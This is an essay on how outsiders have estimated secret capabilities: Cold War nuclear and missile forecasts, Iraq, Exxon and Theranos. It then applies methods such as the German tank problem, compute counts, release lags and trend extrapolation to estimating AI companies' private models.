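Outsiders seldom put a number on what the NSA could do, but governments that feared each other's weapons had to, because they needed to decide how much to spend and how soon. Their analysts estimated when an enemy would have an atomic bomb or how many missiles it had deployed, and defectors, inspectors and opened archives later revealed the truth. Some estimates were too high and others too low, sometimes for the same country.

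### The German bomb and the Soviet bomb

In December 1938 two chemists in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, split the uranium atom. Many of the physicists who later built the American bomb had studied in Germany or fled from it. They knew how able their former colleagues were, and assumed those colleagues would work as hard on a bomb as they themselves were. Intelligence analysts call it mirror-imaging when people assume that the other side thinks and acts as they would.

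Some evidence supported the fear that Germany was building an atomic bomb. Albert Einstein told President Roosevelt in a letter in August 1939 that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had seized. After invading Norway, the Germans also ordered more heavy water, a material used in some nuclear reactors. Both facts were consistent with a bomb programme, but also with the small reactor project that Germany actually had. By 1942 the German army had decided that a bomb would come too late to affect the war, and German scientists never achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction. British analysts concluded in early 1944 that Germany was doing no large-scale work. The Americans wanted proof, and got it that November when a scientific mission travelling behind the Allied armies found a German physicist's papers in Strasbourg.

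American analysts made the opposite mistake with the Soviet Union, expecting its first atomic bomb later than it came. In July 1948 the CIA sent President Truman a memorandum, *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, now on the Atomic Archive website. It gave mid-1950 as the earliest date by which a Soviet bomb was "remotely possible", and mid-1953 as the most probable date. The first Soviet bomb exploded in Kazakhstan on 29 August 1949, nearly four years before the probable date and about ten months before the earliest one.

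Burr (2009), who edited the declassified documents, recounts that on 20 September 1949 CIA analysts repeated their estimate that the Soviet Union would probably have its first atomic bomb in 1953. The Soviets had tested one three weeks earlier, and the US Air Force already had debris from it. Truman announced the test on 23 September. The CIA's director then told a congressional committee that the agency had been wrong by only "a few months". He was counting from the earliest date the agency had thought possible, until the committee's chairman read out the probable date.

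Soviet security was very tight, but the analysts also neglected evidence they had. The CIA's own agents had learned that factories in Soviet-occupied Germany were making distilled calcium, which is needed to produce uranium metal, and the office that wrote the estimates did not consider it. Nor did the analysts know how deeply Soviet spies had penetrated the American project, which saved the Soviet Union a year or two. (The Soviets had an easier time with the American secret, since they had these spies as well as a physicist, Georgy Flerov, who noticed that American papers on fission had stopped appearing.)

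Analysts made the error worse by mirror-imaging, or assuming that the Soviets would act as the Americans had. A 1949 estimate, in a document from the National Security Archive, mentioned signs that the Soviets had completed a plant for extracting plutonium. The analysts took this into account in their earliest date for a Soviet bomb. But they added that the Soviets might have built the plant before they had anything to extract, as the Americans had done during the war, which made their most alarming evidence seem less serious.

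The United States detected the first Soviet atomic test through regular monitoring, not forecasting. From the spring of 1949, American aircraft routinely carried filters that could pick up radioactive dust. The system had raised 111 alarms with natural causes, such as earthquakes, before the 112th turned out to be a bomb. If the government had scheduled the monitoring around the date analysts thought most probable for a Soviet bomb, it could easily have missed the explosion.

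According to the Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project*, the timing of the first Soviet thermonuclear test, in August 1953, shocked the Americans again. The test came nine months after the first American hydrogen bomb test, although the Soviet device had a simpler design.

### Soviet missiles and Soviet germs

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. In October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. For the next four years many Americans believed in a "missile gap", a growing Soviet lead in these weapons.

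The agencies explained how they reached their main forecast in *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964* (1959), a secret estimate that the State Department's Office of the Historian later published. They reasoned from what Soviet planners ought to want, without a count of missiles in the field. The Soviets would need 400 to 500 missiles on launchers by mid-1961 to be highly confident of crippling American bomber bases and unprotected missile sites. That would take a crash programme, and the agencies saw no sign of one. They therefore assumed that the Soviets wanted a smaller but still "substantial" force, and forecast 140 to 200 missiles.

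The Air Force disagreed, mostly about the later years. It believed that Soviet leaders would not be content with deterrence and were aiming for decisive superiority. In September 1961 new evidence forced what *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), from the same State Department collection, called a "sharp downward revision":

| Soviet ICBMs ready on launchers | 1959 estimate | Air Force, 1959 | September 1961 estimate | Air Force, 1961 |
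|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1961 | 140–200 | 185 | 10–25 | About 50 |
| Mid-1962 | 250–350 | 385 | – | About 100 |
| Mid-1963 | 350–450 | 640 | 75–125 | About 250 |

Even the revised figure was probably too high. According to a later estimate, also from the Office of the Historian, the first-generation missile was deployed at four launchers in a single complex. Excluding the test range, the 1959 forecast for 1961 was 35 to 50 times too high.

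The American agencies were right that Soviet industry could build a large missile force, but after seeing a successful test they wrongly assumed that Soviet leaders had decided to build one. The first missile was powerful but too cumbersome to deploy widely, and in about 1958 the leaders apparently decided to build only a few and continue developing a better one.

Soviet boasting encouraged overestimates of the country's missile force. In February 1959 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, announced that his country had organised mass production of ICBMs. A CIA paper that June accepted this as fact, according to an internal history reprinted in Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, the CIA's collection on the missile gap. In 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the West, reported that Khrushchev was bluffing.

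American self-interest also pushed the estimates up. Bird and Bird point out that the highest figures came from the Air Force, whose budget stood to gain most from a Soviet missile threat. In 1960 the Air Force expected about 200 Soviet missiles by mid-1961, while the Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, expected about 50. The lower figure was closer but still far too high.

The sceptics had a harder task than the alarmists, because ruling out further missile sites required a nearly complete search, while one photograph could prove that a site existed. In April 1960 a group of military and intelligence analysts concluded that the test range was the only operational Soviet ICBM site. This contradicted the official estimate but could not overturn it while so much of the Soviet Union remained unphotographed. The first successful spy satellite, in August 1960, returned more usable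 pictures of the country than all 24 earlier U-2 flights. By September 1961 the agencies believed they had good coverage of more than half of the areas most likely to contain missile sites, and the suspected sites were turning out to be empty.

The same agencies had estimated the Soviet Union's shorter-range missiles well, so secrecy alone does not explain the error. Their figure of 250 to 300 launchers hardly changed when the photographs arrived. For these missiles they had plenty of material on production, training and deployment, and did not have to work out a number from assumptions about Soviet aims.

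A draft paper in the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1968) argued that the estimates had contributed to the crisis but had not caused it. It attributed the crisis to the impression that the Soviet successes of 1957 had made on analysts, politicians and the public. The CIA was defending its own record, but the estimates were certainly not the only thing contributing to the arms race.

Satellites could settle the argument about missiles because a launch site is large and has a recognisable shape. They were much less useful for assessing the Soviet biological weapons programme, which Western governments underestimated for most of two decades. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention banning such weapons and soon afterwards greatly expanded its work on them. Much of this work took place inside Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian drug and vaccine enterprise and had buildings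 and fermenters like those of a real one.

In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The United States suspected a breach of the Biological Weapons Convention, but the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who advised the American government, found this explanation plausible but later led the research that disproved it. The Soviet biological weapons programme employed tens of thousands of people, but its scale became clear only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989.

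Mirror-imaging, or assuming that the other side thinks as you do, probably also helped make Western estimates of the Soviet germ weapons programme too low and Soviet estimates of the American one too high. President Nixon had ended the American programme in 1969, partly because his advisers saw little military use for germ weapons in a country with nuclear ones. Many in the West found it hard to see why Soviet leaders would judge differently. Ken Alibek, a senior Soviet scientist at Biopreparat, had assumed that the Americans were secretly continuing their programme, as his own country was, but he changed his mind after visiting their former sites in 1991.

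### Iraq: from one error to its opposite

In November 1990 American agencies judged that Iraq would probably not have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s, because they had not detected a formal, coordinated programme. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found a large programme that was pursuing several ways of enriching uranium. These included electromagnetic separation, which few outsiders had thought to look for. The United States had used this method in the Second World War and then abandoned it as inefficient.

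Twelve years later the same agencies made the opposite mistake. In October 2002 they reported that Iraq had restarted its nuclear weapons programme and probably held up to 500 tonnes of chemical weapons. The United States invaded in March 2003, and its search teams found no such stockpiles and no attempt to restart the nuclear programme. Saddam Hussein had ended that programme in 1991 and secretly ordered his hidden weapons destroyed the same year.

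The *Case Study* of Iraq (2005) by the WMD Commission, a presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb, traces much of the second error to the first. Analysts had learned in 1991 that Iraq could hide a whole programme from them. They began with the reasonable hypothesis that it was doing so again, and over the years this became a presumption. During 2002 they worried that "they may again be facing a surprise similar to the one in 1991". They came to require proof that Iraq did not have the weapons, and the nuclear analysts told the commission that only a very well-placed and reliable human source could have supplied it.

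The most important evidence was Iraq's attempt to buy high-strength aluminium tubes, which the agencies discovered in 2001. The CIA concluded that the tubes were for gas centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium. But they had exactly the same dimensions and material as the tubes of a rocket that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. Nuclear specialists at the Department of Energy thought the tubes were poorly suited to centrifuges and more likely meant for rockets.

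The CIA relied instead on the Army's rocket experts, who considered the specifications far too precise for a rocket. These experts did not know what precision the Iraqi rocket, or even comparable American rockets, required. Iraqi engineers had tightened the specifications partly because they feared a demanding boss and had no time to find out why their rockets were inaccurate.

When Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, the CIA called this a cover story. Analysts treated other contrary evidence the same way. An Iraqi defector, code-named Curveball, made up a story about mobile germ-weapon factories. When satellite photographs contradicted it, analysts supposed that the photographs showed an Iraqi deception. Several sources said Iraq had no banned weapons left, but intelligence officers dismissed their reports as disinformation. The commission concluded that analysts had built a theory that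 almost no evidence could disprove.

A little arithmetic shows what is wrong with reading absence as concealment. Suppose an analyst is 80% sure that a country has a hidden programme, and believes that a search would miss it half the time. After three independent searches that find nothing, the probability should fall to

(0.8 × 0.5³) / (0.8 × 0.5³ + 0.2) = 33%

If the country could defeat every search, the probability would stay at 80%. However skilled the concealment, finding nothing cannot push the figure up.

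Obstruction is different, because a country with something to hide is more likely to obstruct inspectors. Iraq did obstruct them, which made the agencies' suspicion understandable. But Saddam had another motive, which was to keep his enemies, especially Iran, from learning how weak he was. One source had said before the war that Iraq would never admit it had no such weapons, because admitting it would be suicide in the Middle East. In twelve years the agencies produced no papers on the possibility that Saddam had destroyed his weapons.

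Other errors made the evidence look stronger than it was. Satellite photography of suspected Iraqi weapons sites more than doubled between 2001 and 2002, but the analysts did not know how much it had increased. They took the additional activity in the pictures as a sign that Iraq was doing more, when much of it may have shown up only because there were more pictures. The chemical weapons analysts had also been coming to think that Iraq had little left, until Curveball's claims about biological weapons persuaded them that a country hiding one kind of weapon was probably hiding the other.

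The Carnegie Endowment, a research institute in Washington, disputed that the trouble had been building since 1991, arguing that the published American assessments were fairly reasonable until 2002. The commission's own chronology partly supports this. In December 2000, nine years after the surprise of 1991, the agencies still saw no major steps towards a new nuclear programme. Fear of another surprise helps explain why analysts read the tubes as they did, but not why the estimate changed when it did. The tubes appeared in 2001, and analysts told the commission that the approaching war had pushed them towards the worst case. The commission found no evidence that politicians had pressed them to change their judgements.

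The State Department's intelligence bureau had the same history to learn from but did not accept the conclusion. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *WMD in Iraq*, the bureau found the evidence inadequate and declined to predict when Iraq would complete "activities it does not now see happening".

Jervis (2010) is more forgiving of the majority in *Why Intelligence Fails*. Jervis, a political scientist who studied the Iraq failure for the US government, agrees that the analysts made significant errors and ignored what they could have inferred from missing evidence. But he thinks better work would have made them less certain without reversing their conclusion. At several points, the wrong view explained the available information better than the truth did. He also warns against studying only failures, since analysts may have had the same habits when they were right. This warning also applies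 to mirror-imaging, because people who assume that a rival thinks as they do are often correct, and nobody investigates those cases.

### What Exxon knew and what Theranos lacked

Companies also keep secrets, and two well-documented cases show that they may know more than they admit or have less technology than they advertise.

In 2015 journalists uncovered internal documents in which scientists at the oil company Exxon had warned their managers about global warming since at least 1977. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (2023), Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes measured how good Exxon's private science was. They examined 104 documents, found 16 projections of future temperatures in 12 of them, and compared each projection with the warming that followed, up to 2019.

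The company's scientists had projected average warming of 0.20 ± 0.04 °C per decade. Of the 16 projections, 10 were statistically consistent with the observed trend, or 12 when Supran and colleagues allowed for differences between the expected and actual amounts of greenhouse gas. When they counted whole graphs and tables instead of separate scenarios, 10 out of 12 passed the first test and 9 out of 12 passed the second. Depending on the method, between 63% and 83% of the projections were accurate.

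Supran and colleagues also gave each projection a skill score, where 100% means perfect agreement with later temperatures and zero means no better than a forecast of no change. The models that the company's scientists had built or run averaged 72% for temperature over time. A graph in a confidential 1982 briefing scored 82%. The three scenarios that the NASA scientist James Hansen presented to Congress in 1988 scored between 38% and 66%.

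Exxon was not ahead of outside science, however, since its average projection matched those of academic and government models within the margin of uncertainty. Some of the work was also public. Five of the 12 documents were published papers, and academics had helped to build most of the company's models. The company concealed the contrast between this work and its public position. In 2000 its chief executive wrote that science could not yet support reasonable predictions of climate change. An outsider would have badly underestimated the company's knowledge by relying on such statements, but would have been about right to assume that its scientists knew what other scientists knew.

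Two of the three researchers have given expert input to lawsuits against oil companies, and all three could study only documents that had become public. Neither fact changes how the projections in those documents compare with the thermometer record, but the researchers could not tell whether the company held other projections that were better or worse.

Theranos, a Californian company founded in 2003, claimed that it could run hundreds of medical tests on a few drops of blood from a fingertip. By 2014 investors valued it at about $9 billion. The company called its methods trade secrets and published almost nothing about them in scientific journals, as the Stanford medical researcher John Ioannidis pointed out in February 2015. That October the Wall Street Journal reported that Theranos ran most of its tests on ordinary machines from other manufacturers. Its own device could handle only about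 a dozen of the more than 200 tests the company offered. In 2022 a jury convicted its founder, Elizabeth Holmes, of defrauding investors.

Secrecy helped Theranos because outsiders assumed the most flattering explanation for it. A firm might want to protect a revolutionary device from competitors or prevent an inspection that would show its device did not work. Competition discouraged outsiders from checking. The pharmacy chain Walgreens hired a laboratory expert to examine the technology, but Theranos refused to let him see its laboratory. Walgreens signed up anyway, partly because its executives feared losing the deal to a rival chain, as the journalist John Carreyrou later reported.

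### How far AI companies resemble these cases

AI companies are also secretive, and much of the outside evidence about them is as ambiguous as Iraq's aluminium tubes. A large purchase of chips could mean that a company plans to train a much stronger model or to serve more customers with its existing one. After a hidden model has surprised them once, observers may be tempted, like the Iraq analysts, to assume that there is another whenever a company is silent.

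Rivalry also distorts the evidence. A company that wants more investment or lighter regulation benefits if people believe a competitor, or China, is close behind or already ahead, much as the Air Force benefited from the belief that the Soviet missile force was large. Companies have reasons to exaggerate their own progress to investors and recruits, as Khrushchev did to his enemies. They may also have reasons to play down a dangerous ability to regulators, which is closer to what Exxon did. Knowing the audience for a statement therefore helps outsiders judge whether it may overstate or understate AI capabilities.

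Outsiders studying AI companies have an easier task in other respects. Probably only six or seven senior officials knew of Saddam's decision to halt his weapons programmes. A Soviet scientist who wanted to describe his work to the West had to defect, whereas an AI researcher can resign and join a competitor. Confidentiality agreements limit what former employees can say, and Theranos used lawyers to frighten its former employees, but people who change jobs still take with them their knowledge of what works. This makes it hard for one company to keep a method secret for as long as IBM and the NSA kept differential cryptanalysis secret.

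AI companies sell access to their public models, so anyone with an account can test them, whereas nobody outside the Soviet Union could try out a Soviet missile. Selling a product does not always let customers check a company's claims. Theranos had customers, but its patients could not easily tell whether a result was wrong or which machine had produced it. Users of an AI model can run a program it has written or check its proof, so a company would find it hard to fake a strong public model for long. These tests set only a lower bound on what the company's private models can do.

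Finally, several frontier AI companies use similar chips and methods, and their staff have often moved between them. This makes mirror-imaging safer than it was between Washington and Moscow. Researchers at one company can reasonably guess that a rival has found roughly what they have, just as Exxon's private projections matched those of academics studying the same physics. The guess is least reliable where the rival had a choice. The Soviet Union could have built hundreds of its first missile but preferred to wait for a better one. An AI company may likewise decide not to train the largest model it can, and an observer who judges its private models by its computing power alone would then overestimate them, as American intelligence overestimated Soviet missiles in 1959.

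## Estimates from computing power, release dates and public trends

Outsiders can estimate an AI company's private capabilities by counting its chips, noting how long it held back earlier models, and extending the trend in the scores of models that anyone can test. A small group in London used similar evidence during the Second World War, when it estimated German production from the serial numbers on captured equipment. Its estimates were much more accurate than those of American analysts in 1959, who overestimated the Soviet missile force by reasoning from what Soviet planners ought to want.

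### The German tank problem

Early in World War II, the Allies estimated German output by extending prewar figures or by sifting reports from spies and prisoners. Ruggles and Brodie (1947), in *An Empirical Approach to Economic Intelligence in World War II*, recall that analysts could find a report to support any level of output for any factory, so that "intelligence was bent to the preconceptions in our own minds". In early 1943 the Economic Warfare Division of the American embassy in London began to study the markings on captured tyres, and later on tanks, trucks, guns and rockets. German manufacturers numbered these products in order so that they could trace defects and supply the right spare parts, and analysts could use the numbers to estimate how many had been made.

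Suppose the tanks carry the numbers 1 to N, and the Allies capture k of them at random. The highest number they find is m. There must be at least m tanks, so m is a lower bound, and the gaps between the captured numbers suggest how much higher the total is. Below m there are m − k numbers that the Allies haven't seen. The captured tanks divide these into k gaps, counting the one below the lowest captured number, so the average gap is (m − k)/k, or m/k − 1. The unseen stretch above m is one more gap, and there is no reason to expect it to be longer or shorter than the others. The best estimate therefore adds one average gap to the highest number:

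N ≈ m + m/k − 1

If the captured tanks carry the numbers 19, 40, 42 and 60, the gaps before them contain 18, 20, 1 and 17 unseen numbers, an average of 14. Adding this average to the highest number gives an estimate of 60 + (60/4 − 1) = 74 tanks.

*Lessons from the German Tank Problem* (Clark, Gonye and Miller, 2021) reaches the same formula by counting all the samples that the Allies might have drawn. It shows that when k tanks are captured out of N, the highest number in the sample is on average k(N + 1)/(k + 1). With 74 tanks and four captures, this is 60. A single sample can still mislead, but the error shrinks quickly as the captures increase. *The German Tank Problem & Navigating by Scent* (France, 2026), which adapts the formula for robots that search for the source of a smell, gives the variance of the estimate. For 74 tanks, it implies a typical error of about 15 with four captures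 and about 3 with 20.

The London group used this reasoning shortly before the Normandy landings to estimate how many Panther tanks Germany was making, when the Allies had only two to examine. A Panther ran on 48 wheels with rubber tyres, and each tyre carried the number of its mould. On one of the tanks, about 20 tyres came from the same maker, and their highest mould number was 77. The formula gives 77 + 77/20 − 1, or about 80 moulds. If the maker had had 88 moulds, the chance that all 20 tyres came from the first 77 would have been (77/88)²⁰, about 7%. The group did the same for the other makers and asked British manufacturers how many tyres a mould could produce. It estimated that Germany made 270 Panthers in February 1944, close to the true figure of 276.

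After the war, Ruggles and Brodie compared the group's estimates of monthly tank production with German records and with the figures that American and British intelligence had agreed on in August 1942:

| Month | Tanks actually built | Estimate from serial numbers | Estimate from other intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1940 | 122 | 169 | 1,000 |
| June 1941 | 271 | 244 | 1,550 |
| August 1942 | 342 | 327 | 1,550 |

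The intelligence figures were between 4.5 and 8 times too high. The worst of the statistical estimates was 39% too high, and the other two were within about 10%. The comparison is a little unfair, because the London group started work after August 1942 and had more captured equipment to examine. But when the group finished its first tank report, the accepted intelligence figure for all the tanks Germany had built was still about 40,000, while the estimate from serial numbers was no more than 14,000.

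The formula assumes that serial numbers have no gaps, but tank makers started each new version at a new block of 100 numbers and left the rest of the old block unused. The highest chassis number therefore overstated production. The group noticed that the captured numbers clustered in the lower part of each block, and corrected for this. It later switched to gearbox numbers, which ran in unbroken series. If the first number in a series is unknown, analysts can instead use the spread between the lowest and highest captured numbers, for which Clark and colleagues derive a formula.

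Some of the group's estimates were badly wrong, for reasons that also apply to AI. Its first report on the V-2 rocket missed 1,230 of the 1,900 that Germany had made by mid-September 1944. The Germans had used many early rockets in tests and had numbered them in a different series from the rockets they fired at England and Belgium. The group also counted components of the V-1 flying bomb and estimated that Germany made 18,000 bombs in June and July 1944, but the factories had run short of sheet metal for the final assembly and probably finished no more than 6,000. It underestimated the production of assault guns in 1942 by 71%, largely because its collectors in the field had neglected them.

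### Counting chips

Private AI models don't carry serial numbers, and the version numbers of public ones are a marketing choice. Outsiders can more easily count hardware, and use it to estimate a model's training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that went into training it. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, which explains how the group fills in its database of models, multiplies four numbers:

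training compute = chips × operations per second per chip × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the fraction of their theoretical speed that the chips achieve. They spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other, so it is typically 30–50% in large training runs. Suppose a company trains a model for 100 days on 100,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, at 35% utilisation. The training compute is

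100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.35 × (100 × 86,400) ≈ 3 × 10²⁶ operations

Outsiders may learn the number of chips from the company or a supplier, or estimate it from a site's electricity supply. Nvidia's H100, for several years the standard chip for this work, draws 700 watts. Epoch AI multiplies this by 1.82 to account for the rest of the server and by 1.08 for cooling and other losses, so 100,000 chips need about 138 megawatts. Someone who knows how much power a site uses can work backwards to the number of chips.

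Outsiders seldom know any of these figures exactly. Suppose the number of chips, their speed and the length of the run could each be wrong by a factor of 2. In the worst case, with all three errors in the same direction, the result would be wrong by a factor of 8. Independent errors partly cancel, however. Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition, and independent errors then combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. The natural logarithm of 2 is 0.69, so the combined error is

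√(0.69² + 0.69² + 0.69²) ≈ 1.20, and e^1.20 ≈ 3.3

An estimate of 3 × 10²⁶ therefore covers a range from about 9 × 10²⁵ to 10²⁷. The range should be wider if the errors are related, for example because the chip count and the length of the run come from the same rumour.

Epoch AI labels its compute estimates by how far off they could be. It is 90% confident that the estimates it calls "confident" are within a factor of 3 of the true value, "likely" ones within a factor of 10, and "speculative" ones within a factor of 31. Its estimate for GPT-5, 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations, is speculative, which gives a 90% range of about 2 × 10²⁴ to 2 × 10²⁷. Epoch prefers to count operations directly, which avoids having to guess the utilisation. For a standard language model, the count is about six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) times the number of tokens in the training text,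 but companies rarely publish either figure for their leading models. Epoch also infers some models' compute from their benchmark scores, and warns against using those estimates to study how compute affects scores, because that would be circular.

In *My picture of the present in AI* (2026), published shortly before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimated how many operations the company had used to train the model. He first guessed about 10²⁷, based on Anthropic's overall supply of computing power. He then revised this to about 5 × 10²⁶ by working from one data centre, Amazon's Rainier. In November 2025, Rainier had about 500,000 of Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which could in theory perform 1.7 × 10²⁷ operations a month. Greenblatt assumed that Anthropic had used a third of them for three months at about 30% utilisation.

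A commenter on the post started instead from 300 megawatts of chips and 40% utilisation, and calculated 1.3 × 10²⁷. The two results differ by a factor of 2.6, which is good agreement for this kind of estimate. But both assume that training took three months. If it took six, both results should be doubled, and comparing them would not reveal the mistake.

### Why computing power does not determine capability

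Even an exact figure for training compute would not have told outsiders how capable Mythos was. Epoch AI publishes its compute estimates alongside scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and they match only loosely:

| Model | Released | Training compute (operations) | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 126 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 142 |
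| DeepSeek-R1 (updated) | May 2025 | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | 142 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 147 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148 |

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, trained V3 with about a sixth of GPT-4's estimated compute, and V3 scored seven points higher. An observer who predicted V3's performance from its compute, using GPT-4 as the reference, would have expected it to be weaker than GPT-4. In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, published on the blog of the AI safety group Redwood Research, Buck and Anders recall that V3 was much better than most people seem to have expected, including employees of American AI companies.

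Less than a month after V3, DeepSeek released the first version of R1, which had learned to reason at length before answering. It scored almost seven points more than V3. The updated version in the table needed only about a fifth more total compute than V3. Most of the gain came from how DeepSeek trained the model after pretraining, which would barely show up in a count of chips.

Judging Grok 4 by its computing power would lead to the opposite error, overestimating its capability. On these estimates, xAI used between seven and eight times as much compute for Grok 4 as OpenAI used for GPT-5, but Grok 4 scored lower. This comparison is weaker than the one with DeepSeek because Epoch considers both compute figures speculative.

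Chip counts also leave out what a company gains from other developers' models. Buck and Anders think that the makers of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, probably relied heavily on distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. The stronger model's developer paid for much of the computing behind the result. A private model may also be distilled from an even larger private model that the company uses only to train other models.

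Finally, AI companies use only some of their chips for training, and the rest for experiments and serving customers. Epoch AI has acknowledged that it lacks a good estimate of how much compute even the best-resourced AI companies use. Outsiders can therefore learn more from a large change in a company's chip count than from the total. A company that suddenly has ten times as many chips can attempt a training run that it previously lacked the chips for.

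### Release lags

Another way to estimate a private model is to start from a public one and ask how old it already was on the day of its release. If a company usually releases its models six months after building them, its best private model should be about six months ahead of its best public one:

private score ≈ public score + pace of progress × release lag

The best public models have recently gained 14 ECI points a year, so a lag of six months amounts to seven points. That is slightly less than the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

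Outsiders have few reliable figures for the lag between development and release, and the known ones measure different things. Buck and Anders estimate that about seven months passed between the end of GPT-4's pretraining and its release. For o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, they count ten months from reports of its method, under the name Q*, in November 2023 to the release of a first version of the model in September 2024. OpenAI may well have spent most of those ten months improving the method, so they do not show that it had a model as good as o1 in November 2023.

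Mythos had a much shorter lag, but only if the lag ends when test results are published rather than when the public can use the model. Anthropic published the results about one month after it started using Mythos internally. Outsiders then knew roughly what the model could do, but most still could not use it. The one-month figure is therefore useful for estimating how far behind the public's knowledge is, but not how far ahead of customers Anthropic's staff are in the tools they use.

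Buck and Anders think that competition has shortened these delays, and that OpenAI could probably no longer hold back a leading model for seven months. They expect delays to lengthen again if one company pulls far ahead, for example because its models speed up its research. That company would be under less pressure to sell its best model. An average of recent delays would then be too short, and the error would be largest when the private models mattered most.

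### Models that never come out

Like the average secret lead in cryptography, an average of past release lags is too low, because it can include only models that were released. Anthropic decided not to make Mythos Preview generally available, citing its large increase in capabilities, and instead used it in a defensive cybersecurity programme with a limited set of partners. A model with no general release date has no lag to include in the average, however long its developer has been using it.

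Suppose a company has built four models. It released three of them after two, four and six months, and has held back the fourth for 18 months so far. The average lag of the released models is four months. If the fourth came out tomorrow, the average would rise to 7.5 months, and each further month of delay would raise it more. Statisticians call the fourth lag censored, because they know only that it is at least 18 months. They usually keep it in the data as a lower bound and use the median instead of the average. The median here is five months, however long the company waits.

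This remedy works only if outsiders know the fourth model exists. The London group could not have corrected for the V-2 test rockets by improving its formula, because the rockets that Germany fired at England and Belgium carried numbers from a different series. Epoch AI's database has the same limitation, since it omits models that nobody has announced. It lists Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician, a system the company announced in May 2026 without releasing, but has no ECI score for it. Epoch AI projects that about 30 models will have passed 10²⁶ operations by the start of 2027, up from one in February 2025, but it counts only publicly announced models whose compute it can estimate.

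Censoring also affects estimates of the gap between a company's public and internal models, because unreleased models have no release date. Companies often withhold models because they are dangerous or commercially valuable. If these models are stronger than average, estimates based on released models will understate both the company's abilities and its release delays. Companies also abandon models that perform badly, which can bias the estimates in the other direction. A model that has stayed private for 18 months may belong to either group.

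### Extending the public trend

An estimate based on a lag also needs a rate of progress. Epoch AI measures this rate by fitting a straight line to the ECI scores of models that set a record on release. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025, the record rose by about 6 points a year among models that do not reason at length before answering. Among reasoning models, which first appeared in September 2024, it has risen by 14 points a year.

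The newer line, extended beyond the data, reaches 168.8 on 3 December 2026. For that date, Epoch gives a 90% probability that the next record-setting model will score between 165 and 175. The range allows for errors in the scores and for the scatter of past models around the line. If the leading company had a release lag of six months and public progress continued at the same pace, its best private model in December would score about 176. This figure is less certain than the public forecast because the lag is a guess.

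Short departures from the trend are hard to interpret, as in the summer of 2026. Claude Fable 5 set a record of 162.5 in June, and by mid-August no later model in Epoch's data had beaten it, although the trend line had risen to 164.5. Two months without a record are not unusual, and Fable 5's score was still within the expected range. Even if the pause had lasted longer, public scores alone could not have shown whether progress had slowed or companies were keeping their newest models private.

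Trends can also change. If the trend for older models had continued, a record-setting model in August 2025 would have scored about 138. GPT-5, released that month, scored 150, a difference equal to nearly two years of progress at the old pace. The public trend changed in September 2024, but OpenAI already had an early form of the method behind the change in November 2023. Anyone who extended the public trend during those ten months left that method out of their estimate. Mythos later scored well above Anthropic's earlier trend on the company's own index, so something similar may have happened there.

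Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests how well eight curves, ranging from a single straight line to a curve that reaches infinity at a fixed date, would have predicted later results. The researchers fitted each curve to the early data, measured its error on models released in the next six months, then added one more model to the data and repeated the test. On three of the four capability measures (the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics tests), the most accurate approach used one line for reasoning models and another for all other models. The line for reasoning models was two to three times as steep.

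Several accelerating curves fit individual measures nearly as well, so the researchers could not determine a precise growth rate. This uncertainty has little effect on a forecast of a few months, because the curves stay close together at first. They are far apart after two years, so the uncertainty matters more when estimating the capabilities of a company believed to be that far ahead.

The acceleration may also be narrower than the index suggests. The three measures that sped up consist mostly of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and companies have concentrated their training. The fourth, WeirdML, was best fitted by a single line with no acceleration. It tests whether models can write machine-learning code with only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. Epoch AI adds that it had only about a year of WeirdML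 results from before reasoning models, which may be too little to detect an acceleration. Outsiders who extend the ECI trend can therefore be more confident in predicting how well a private model writes software than how well it handles tasks that are hard to check.

### Turning points into months

A gap in ECI points means little to most readers, so people often want to know how many months ahead a model is. The simplest conversion is to divide the gap by the pace of progress. At 14 points a year, a gap of eight points is about seven months. But this assumes steady progress, and the record score stays flat between releases and then jumps.

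Epoch AI avoids the assumption by looking up when earlier models reached the same level. It has used this method to compare open-weight models with closed ones, which customers can use only through the developer's service. For each day, it takes the best open model available and finds the most recent date on which the world's best model was no better. The time since that date is the gap. Epoch then averages the daily gaps over the period.

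Kimi K2.6, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, came out on 20 April 2026 and scored 151.6. Closed models had passed that level five months earlier, on 18 November 2025, when Google released Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.5. Before then, the best closed models had scored about 150. Three days after K2.6 came out, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 159.4, about eight points more than K2.6.

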